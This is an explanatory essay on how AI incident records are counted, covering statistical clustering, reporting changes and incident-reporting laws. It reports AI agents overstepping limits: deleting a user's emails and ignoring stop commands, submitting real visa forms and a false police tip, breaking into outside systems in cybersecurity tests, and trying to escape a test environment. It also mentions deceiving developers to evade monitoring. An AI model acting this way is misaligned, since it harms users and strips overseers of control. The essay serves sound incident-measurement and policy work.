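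There were 65 incidents in the first 32 days (2.0 a day) and 319 in the last 32 days (10.0 a day). Shaffer Shane and colleagues compared the daily counts with two standard tests. Welch's t-test, which compares averages without assuming that the two periods are equally variable, gave a t of 10.29 and a p-value of about 10⁻¹². The Mann–Whitney test, which compares every day in one period with every day in the other, gave a similar p-value. The later day had more incidents in nearly all of the 1,024 pairs.

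The t-statistic also reveals the dispersion, which the paper doesn't give for these two periods. It is the difference between the daily averages divided by its standard error:

10.29 = 7.94 / √((v₀ + v₁) / 32)

where v₀ and v₁ are the variances of the daily counts. Solving for their sum gives 19.0. If the counts were Poisson, it would equal the sum of the two daily means, which is 12.0. The daily φ is therefore about 1.6, and a little of that comes from the upward trend within each period. Over the whole five months, Shaffer Shane and colleagues report a similar figure of 1.8 after fitting a trend.

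Merging the duplicate posts keeps φ this low. Of the 895 posts, 112 are about one event, in which an agent built with the open-source software OpenClaw deleted the emails of Summer Yue, a safety researcher at Meta, and ignored her commands to stop. The next largest group has 11 posts. Since φ is the average size of the cluster containing a randomly chosen post, the group sizes in the paper imply a φ of about 15 for unmerged posts. Without the Yue posts, it would be about 1.5.

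| Record | What is counted | φ | Actual error rate at a nominal 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-driving cars | Incidents per month | 1.2 | 7% |
| Self-driving cars | Press reports per month | 12 to 14 | 32% to 33% |
| Deepfakes | Incidents per month | 1.85 | 11% |
| Scheming | Incidents per day | 1.6 | 10% |
| Scheming | Posts, before merging | about 15 | 34% |

Posts about the same incident aren't always merged correctly. The software had combined five posts about Replit, a coding tool, and a manual check split them into five incidents. But according to the paper, two of the posts report the deletion of a production database, two report the wiping of a codebase, and the fifth is a round-up of failures by several products. That looks more like two or three incidents than five. A few such mistakes wouldn't matter here, but they could in a record of 30 incidents.

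### Could clustering explain the rise?

With 65 and 319 incidents in equal periods, the break-even φ is about 50 if z is calculated from the logarithm of the ratio of the counts, or about 60 if it is calculated from their difference. A daily φ of 1.6 is far below both.

The break-even applies to the 32-day totals, which may vary more than the daily φ suggests, so the comparison is slightly less one-sided. In the negative binomial test, the rise would stop being significant if the monthly rate's standard deviation were at least two thirds of its mean. That would be a lot of variation for a stable system, but perhaps not for a record that depends on what people discuss on X.

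The days in between averaged 3.6 incidents a day, so most of the increase came at the end. The last period includes the Yue story, which people posted about for 17 days. A story like that can lead others to post their own bad experiences with agents. Merging removes the repeated posts about Yue but not the posts about other incidents that her story prompted, and these make the counts on neighbouring days more alike than either test assumes.

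Shaffer Shane and colleagues also fitted a regression to all 152 days. Incidents grew by about 47% a month, or 27% after controlling for the number of posts about scheming and the number of negative posts about AI. With these controls, the p-value is 7 × 10⁻¹⁰ in a Poisson model and 0.006 in a negative binomial model. Correcting the Poisson result for a φ of 1.8 would only raise its p-value to about 4 × 10⁻⁶, and reaching 0.006 would take a φ of about 5. The negative binomial model therefore seems to allow for more overdispersion than the data contain, and the evidence for a rise in *recorded* incidents is probably stronger than its p-value suggests.

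### Could changes in reporting explain it?

The more serious doubt is that an incident enters the record only if a user notices it, takes a screenshot, posts it on X with suitable words, and provides enough evidence to score at least 5.

Shaffer Shane and colleagues use two groups of posts as controls. Posts that passed the first filter, roughly those about AI systems misbehaving, grew 1.7-fold between the two periods, and posts that combined AI with a negative reaction grew about 1.3-fold. Incidents grew 4.9-fold, so they nearly tripled as a share of the first group and more than tripled as a share of the second. If people had only been complaining more, the shares should have stayed about the same.

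These are sensible controls, and few other incident records have any. But they measure how much people talk about AI, while the record also depends on how often people post good evidence. If developers routinely added screenshots of the agent's log to their complaints, the share of posts that scored 5 or more would rise even if the agents hadn't changed. Three quarters of the incidents scored exactly 5, the lowest score that counts, so modestly better evidence could make many more posts count as incidents. Claude's scores agreed well with those of human experts, slightly better than the experts agreed with each other, but that comparison used only 52 posts.

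The data also lack a measure of exposure. During the five months, developers released OpenClaw and several models designed to work as agents, including Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. More people were letting AI systems run commands and edit files, which gave the systems more opportunities to do something their users had forbidden.

With a φ of 1.6, the tolerance factor c from the rate test is 3.7, so the rise remains significant at 5% unless exposure and reporting together grew by at least that factor. If the 1.7-fold growth in posts is a fair measure of reporting, the use of agents would have had to grow about 2.2-fold in four months, which is quite plausible for a new kind of product. The paper doesn't claim to have ruled this out, and it states that its method can't reliably track changes in how prone models are to scheme.

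The Yue incident also shows how differently the same event can be recorded in two places. It produced 112 posts on X within 17 days. The AI Incident Database dates it to 23 February 2026 but added it only in the batch that began in May. The posts are clearly better for early warning. The database has an advantage for measuring trends because one viral week doesn't change it much, but it missed most of the other 697 incidents.

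### The rise in July 2026

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience now runs this search continuously as the Loss of Control Observatory, with funding from the UK government's AI Security Institute. According to IT之家's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026), a Chinese technology news report, the Observatory's latest figures are 158 incidents in June 2026 and 306 in July, an increase of 94%, and 1,664 in the year so far.

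After allowing for July's extra day, z is 6.4 and the break-even φ is about 15. Clustering within the month can't explain the rise if the Observatory still merges duplicates as carefully as before, but it could have if the Observatory had counted raw posts, which have a φ of about 15.

Comparing July with June is misleading, however, because June was probably unusually quiet. If the yearly total runs to the end of July, January to May had about 1,200 incidents, or 7.9 a day, compared with 5.3 a day in June and 9.9 in July. July was therefore about 24% above the January to May average, a much smaller rise than 94%, and the break-even φ for this smaller rise is only about 4.

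A varying rate could easily account for a difference of that size. If the monthly rate has a standard deviation of more than about 11% of its mean, July is not significantly higher than January to May. For comparison, June alone was a third below the January to May average. July's 9.9 incidents a day is also no higher than the 10.0 a day that Shaffer Shane and colleagues found for the 32 days up to 12 March. The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026) may be right if only calendar months are compared, or the Observatory may have changed its method since the spring. If the method is the same, the number of recorded incidents jumped in February and March, fell by June, and returned to about its February and March level in July.

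The Observatory's researchers acknowledge that posts on X give only a partial picture. According to Eastern Eye, software developers using AI at work posted most of this year's cases. The record therefore mainly covers what happens to people who code with agents and post about it. A change in how many of them use X, or in which coding tool is popular, could move the count by more than 24%.

The OECD's monitor also recorded the rise, but as a single entry, *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026). That entry covers all of July's incidents because the monitor groups news articles by event, and the articles reported the surge as one event. July therefore counts as one incident in the OECD's record and 306 in the other.

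## What disclosures and reporting laws count as one incident

Running a rate test requires deciding where one incident ends and the next begins. Companies decide this when they disclose what their models did, and lawmakers decide it when they define what companies must report.

### Twenty visa applications

In October 2026, Anthropic told the US State Department that a model it was testing had submitted visa applications through the department's public website. Hoefer (2026) writes in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that the model was supposed to fill out a practice copy of the form. The copy failed to load, so the model used the real form and submitted 20 incomplete applications. Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) report in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* that the model sent one in May and 19 in August, and that the department processed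 none.

If each application counts as one incident and exposure was the same in both months, the rate test compares 1 with 19 and gives a p-value of about 0.00002. If all the applications in a month count as one incident, the test compares 1 with 1 and gives a p-value of 0.75.

The choice also matters when the record contains more incidents. Suppose a regulator has recorded 10 unrelated incidents in each half of the year, with equal exposure, and then adds the visa applications.

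| How the applications are counted | First half | Second half | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each application separately | 11 | 29 | 0.003 |
| One incident per month | 11 | 11 | 0.58 |
| One incident, dated by the first application | 11 | 10 | 0.67 |
| One incident, dated by its discovery in September | 10 | 11 | 0.50 |

The applications seem to share a cause, so they are better counted as one incident when testing whether models have become more dangerous. A count of 20 is right for measuring the burden on the department, which might have had to deal with every form.

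Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups the cases by behaviour instead. One of its four categories is wrongly submitting a sensitive form on a real website. A false homicide tip that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police probably belongs in this category too. Counting each category as one incident would then combine the tip with the visa applications, even if they had different causes.

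### Runs, targets and causes

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The incidents involved seven test runs. Four of the runs attacked the same target, and Anthropic counted them as one incident. The same outside partner built all the tests, and in each case a configuration error left the model connected to the internet. A regulator could therefore count seven runs, four incidents or, if the errors had a common origin, one cause.

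A month later, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covered a test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which a model took actions beyond the test's intended scope in nine of 43 runs. Its title refers to these nine runs as one incident. Together, the two reports describe 16 such runs, grouped into five incidents. Grouping runs and counting each one separately are both defensible, but a company that counted separately would report about three times as many incidents on the same evidence, and so appear more dangerous.

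Unlike most incident counts, the Institute's figure has a known exposure of 43 runs. Suppose a newer model took such actions in 18 of 43 runs of the same test. The rate test would give a p-value of 0.061. But each run can count only once, so the number of runs with such actions varies less than a Poisson count. Fisher's exact test, the standard method for comparing two proportions in small samples, allows for this and would give 0.031. The difference between the two tests disappears when incidents are rare, as they are in ordinary use.

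A shared test setup is also less of a problem here, because all the models face the same conditions. Anthropic made such a comparison by rebuilding part of one incident as a simulation. Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and two newer models did so in roughly 30%. A change in reporting could not produce that difference. However, the newer models acted harmfully only after stating that their environment was simulated, and Anthropic is cautious about how far the result applies to the real world.

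### Tens of thousands of episodes

The largest count so far comes from unnamed sources. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers are reviewing tens of thousands of episodes in which models took steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. The total includes both internal tests and real use, and both successful and failed attempts. In some of the tests, the companies were trying to make the models misbehave.

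A total like this mainly depends on how much testing the companies do. Mills gives the example of Anthropic's Opus 5.5, which tried to leave its sealed test environment in 1.5% of runs of an experiment that it could not complete any other way. If the rate stays steady, a company that doubles its testing to be careful will also double its count. Mills's sources put the number of test runs at hundreds of thousands or more. The number of runs is itself a poor measure of exposure unless the mix of tests stays the same, because an experiment designed to provoke misbehaviour produces far more episodes than an ordinary one.

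Clustering could also explain a rise in such a total. Suppose a company recorded 20,000 episodes in one quarter and 22,000 in the next, with equal exposure. The z is 9.8 and the break-even φ is about 35, so the increase would stop being significant if a typical episode shared its cause with more than about 34 others. Developers can run the same task thousands of times, so one badly designed task could produce a far larger cluster.

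Counting all the episodes as one incident would be just as unhelpful, because they include many kinds of behaviour. A reviewer would have to sort them by cause, separate tests from real use, and divide each group's count by its number of runs.

### What the laws define

As of July 2025, researchers had not agreed on a definition either, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). The paper adopted a working definition broader than those in most laws, covering both events that caused real-world harm and *near misses*, which could have caused harm but did not.

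| Rule | What companies must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Deaths; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement" |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Similar harms, and serious cybersecurity breaches | 15 days; 10 for a death; 5 for a cybersecurity breach; 2 for critical infrastructure |
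| California, SB 53 | "Critical safety incidents" | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York, RAISE Act | "Critical safety incidents" | 72 hours |

Article 73 applies to providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices. Under the Act's original timetable, the article applies from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the main duties for high-risk systems. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had a separate duty to report serious incidents since August 2025. The code of practice is a voluntary way to meet that duty.

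California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It defines four types of critical safety incident:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), or their theft or alteration, if this leads to death or injury
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- harm from a "catastrophic risk", which the law defines as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident
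- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect the same day and requires annual independent audits of large developers from 2028. Auditors could check whether a company groups its incidents the same way each year, which nobody outside the company can easily do now.

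The deadlines generally start when a company learns of an incident, which can be long after it happened. The model sent the false tip to the Philadelphia police in July, Anthropic detected it in late September, and the police heard about it in early October. The police criticised the delay of roughly two months, but a company could take that long to notice an incident and still meet a 15-day deadline.

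### What the reports contain

None of these rules was written to measure a trend. California requires reports to include the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies and a short description, but not how much people used the model. The reports alone therefore give a count of incidents but not a rate per use. Article 73 doesn't require a measure of exposure either.

The EU's code of practice comes closest to what a test needs. It calls for the incident's start and end dates, the chain of events, a root cause analysis, and related patterns such as data on near misses. A regulator could use these to link reports that share a cause. But the code doesn't call for exposure data, and the reports go to the EU's AI Office, so outside researchers can't use them to check a claimed trend.

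From 2027, California will publish an anonymised, aggregated summary of the incidents each year. This protects trade secrets and security details, but readers could not tell from a single total whether 20 incidents had separate causes or the same one.

The state could fix this without identifying any company by publishing the sum of the cluster sizes and the sum of their squares. Dividing the second by the first gives φ. In the record with 20 unrelated incidents and 20 separately counted visa applications, the sizes total 40 and their squares total 420, so φ is 10.5. This is above the break-even φ of about 2.8 for a rise from 11 to 29, so a reader with only the two sums could tell that clustering might explain the rise.

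### The Hugging Face breach

In 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from an AI governance think tank, California officials said the breach did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI did notify the EU authorities.

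This is unsurprising under California's definition. The breach was serious, but three of the four categories require injury or catastrophic harm, and the fourth concerns deception of the developer. The EU's code lists serious cybersecurity breaches as a separate category.

The same event therefore adds nothing to California's mandatory count and could add one to the EU's, although a notification is not necessarily a formal serious-incident report. A database that counted each agent separately would list hundreds of incidents. It would be meaningless to add these counts together, or to compare California's total with the EU's to see where AI is more dangerous. A trend within either record could still be informative if its definition of an incident stayed fixed.

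US federal agencies have since published a definition that might include the breach. Hoefer describes voluntary guidance from October 2026 on "control incidents", in which an agent, without instruction, takes significant actions that compromise its operator's controls. These count even if they affect nobody outside the company. Actions directed by an outside attacker do not count, so a company has to investigate the cause of an event before it knows whether to include it.

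### Harm that builds up from small events

Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, criticize both California's SB 53 and the EU AI Act for assessing each event separately, which can miss harm that accumulates. They point out that SB 53 refers to "a single incident" and has no provision for combining related ones.

Their clearest example is the Grok chatbot, which generated about 6,700 non-consensual sexualised images an hour at its peak. A single image might fall below a severity threshold that the whole episode far exceeds. Counting each image as a separate incident would be no better for measuring trends, because at that rate the images would outnumber all the incidents and hazards on the OECD's list in under three hours.

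The EU rules focus a little less on individual incidents than this criticism suggests. Article 73's two-day deadline for a "widespread infringement" can apply to breaches with common features that one operator commits in at least three member states at the same time. But this deadline concerns violations of EU laws that protect people's interests, and Article 73 doesn't specify how companies should group ordinary incidents.

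Gomez and colleagues propose grouping incidents that share a root cause within a set time window, then assessing the severity of the whole group. The idea comes from DORA, the EU's digital resilience law for financial firms, which requires those firms to combine related IT incidents with the same root cause. Similarly, the EU's medical device law allows manufacturers in some cases to file periodic summaries of similar incidents with a known cause.

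The length of the window affects the count. The visa applications from May and August would form two groups with a one-month window but only one with a six-month window. A regulator who lengthened the window after the first of two periods would reduce the count for the second, even if the systems had not changed.

Gomez and colleagues tested their eight-step procedure on ten incidents. The deepfakes and a case of psychological harm from chatbots reached the highest level of response only because the procedure assessed related events together. This supports grouping, but the test was a walk-through by the procedure's own designers. The severity ratings are also puzzling, because passing the severity step requires level 4 and neither case reached level 4 in any single category of harm. The result seems to depend on how the assessors judged the combined harm, so other assessors might disagree.

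Grouping also doesn't work well for harm with no clear beginning or end. According to OpenAI figures that Gomez and colleagues cite, about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, or some 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. Counting this as one incident would create a permanent emergency under the law, but ignoring it would miss many vulnerable people.

For such cases, they recommend the approach that banks use for fraud. A bank expects some fraud every month and escalates only when losses exceed a tolerance set in advance. The equivalent for chatbots would be an alarm when the rate, severity or distribution of harm changes abnormally. The reporting rule would then include a test for changing rates. With counts as large as 500,000, even a 1% rise would be statistically significant, so the tolerance should depend on how much extra harm is enough to matter.

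Comparing rates also requires a consistent measure. Gomez and colleagues note that OpenAI and Anthropic track overlapping but different kinds of psychological harm, so regulators can't yet compare or combine their figures. Even within one company, a new method of classifying conversations could easily change a rate by more than 1%.

### The case for high thresholds

High thresholds can help officials notice the reports that matter. If each of 20,000 episodes required a separate report, officials would receive about 80 every working day for a year, most of them about events that harmed nobody, and could easily miss the important ones.

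Counts of severe events are also more consistent. People nearly always notice a death, but they may notice a model briefly exceeding its instructions only if they are watching closely. Better monitoring could double the count of minor events and leave the count of deaths almost unchanged. Gomez and colleagues criticise the EU's category of fundamental-rights breaches because it is hard to translate into something a developer can observe. California's thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion are clearer.

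The drawback is that the regulator may have almost no incidents to count. At equal exposure, the rate test needs at least five incidents to show a statistically significant increase. If each one killed or seriously injured more than 50 people, the harm would be disastrous long before the test could detect a trend. California's other categories have lower thresholds, but they too may produce very few reports.

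DORA's thresholds are in between. They include disruption that affects more than 10% of users or 100,000 clients, lasts more than 24 hours, or costs more than €100,000. An AI law could use similar thresholds for individual reports and require a quarterly table of lesser events, grouped by cause, with exposure figures. Officials would have fewer reports to read, and the regulator would still have enough data to test for a rise.

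Companies have an incentive to group incidents differently under different rules. A company can avoid a report by splitting a large event into small ones if reports are due only when one incident exceeds a threshold, and it can keep its count down by merging events if a rising count can lead to a halt. A regulator that uses both kinds of rule should therefore require the same grouping for both.

### How the count can rise when the systems have not changed

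The rules are changing quickly. On 9 October 2026, the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force on advanced AI, responded to Anthropic's disclosure by demanding that all AI companies immediately disclose incidents involving their models. Curi and colleagues note that it did not explain what would happen to companies that failed to comply. If the demand works, companies will disclose more incidents, whether or not more are happening.

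Companies are also changing their own reporting procedures. OpenAI disclosed six incidents in September 2026 while introducing a new internal process for reporting safety issues (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). A process that makes it easier for staff to report problems is an improvement, but it makes counts from before and after its introduction hard to compare.

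Broader legal definitions would have a larger effect. GovAI recommends that mandatory reporting include near misses, as well as incidents during training, testing and internal use. This is reasonable, since companies disclosed the Hugging Face breach voluntarily and other developers could learn from it. But suppose a regulator records 10 incidents in one half-year, then starts counting near misses too, and there are four near misses for every incident. The count rises to 50 even though the systems haven't changed, and the rate test gives a p-value below one in ten million. To avoid this false alarm, the regulator should keep publishing the count under the old definition alongside the new count.

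Retrospective searches can add old incidents to recent counts. Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts from cybersecurity tests in which it believed the model could have reached the internet, and found three incidents. In August 2026 it discovered that the scan had missed some transcripts, which contained a fourth incident, from January. Counting by date of discovery would place that incident seven months too late.

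Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automated first stage flagged 9.2 million of them for Claude to review, and Claude found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. This is reassuring, but 481 million is a misleading measure of exposure because the wider search included many transcripts from other kinds of work, in which such an incident may have been impossible. Three incidents in 141,000 transcripts is about 21 per million, while four in 481 million is about 0.008 per million, some 2,600 times lower. A company could therefore report a far lower incident rate just by switching from the first denominator to the second.

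Better monitoring biases the comparison in the other direction. Anthropic has introduced more thorough monitoring since these incidents, so it will probably detect a larger share of future ones. If that share doubles, recorded incidents can rise from 10 to 20 even if the system hasn't changed. As with reporting delays, the regulator can correct for this by multiplying each period's exposure by that period's detection rate, which here raises the p-value from 0.049 to 0.58.

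The detection rate is hard to know, but a company can estimate it by running its monitors on known incidents. When Anthropic did this with its new offline monitors, they missed one of the three main incidents, though three cases are far too few for a reliable estimate. It is better to also run the new monitor on old transcripts, so that both periods get the same scrutiny. This is possible only if the company has kept the old transcripts, which is one reason to support GovAI's proposal that regulators specify what data developers must preserve.

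### The fields that would separate the explanations

A regulator can distinguish many of these explanations if each report contains a few more details.

| Why the count rose | What happens when incidents are sorted by date of occurrence | Field that reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| One fault caused many events | The rise remains | Cause identifier |
| People used the system more | The rise remains | Exposure |
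| A search found old incidents | Some of the rise moves to earlier periods | Dates of occurrence and discovery |
| A new law covers more events | The rise remains, starting when the law did | Rule that required the report |
| Monitoring improved | The rise remains unless someone rechecks old data | Method of detection |

The date of occurrence is the easiest detail to add to each report, but it can't distinguish a real increase in incidents from the effect of a law that covers only events after its start date. If the increase began on that date, either would make the count rise from then on. Each report should therefore also state which rule required it and whether the previous rules would have required it too.

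Suppose the regulator counted 10 incidents in the first half-year and 20 in the second, using the dates they were reported. Four of the 20 happened in the first half-year, so counting by date of occurrence gives 14 and 16, and the p-value rises from 0.049 to 0.43. Three of the 16 were reportable only under a new law, and excluding them leaves 13. Three of those 13 came from one faulty update, so the second half-year had 11 separate causes. If the 14 earlier incidents all had different causes and exposure was equal in both periods, the apparent doubling becomes a fall from 14 to 11.

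Investigators often learn the cause of an incident only after the first report is due, so companies need to be able to update the cause identifier later. Companies also need to use the same identifier when their incidents share a cause. If two chatbot services rent the same model and both fail after one update, separate identifiers would hide the connection. The regulator or the model's supplier can better assign a shared identifier than the individual services can.

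Companies should report exposure at fixed intervals, not only in incident reports, because otherwise a period without incidents would have no exposure on record. California requires this kind of regular reporting for test mileage in self-driving cars. For agents, exposure could be the number of hours they ran with permission to use the internet or change files, with tests and real use listed separately.

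More detailed reports also expose companies to legal risk. Hoefer points out that a candid account of what failed, and when engineers knew, could help a plaintiff or prosecutor as much as a safety researcher. A company might respond by describing causes vaguely or waiting to disclose that two incidents are linked. GovAI suggests piloting safe harbours, which would give companies some legal protection if they report early and candidly. That could produce better cause identifiers, but it would probably also lead companies to report more incidents, so the regulator should record when the protection began.
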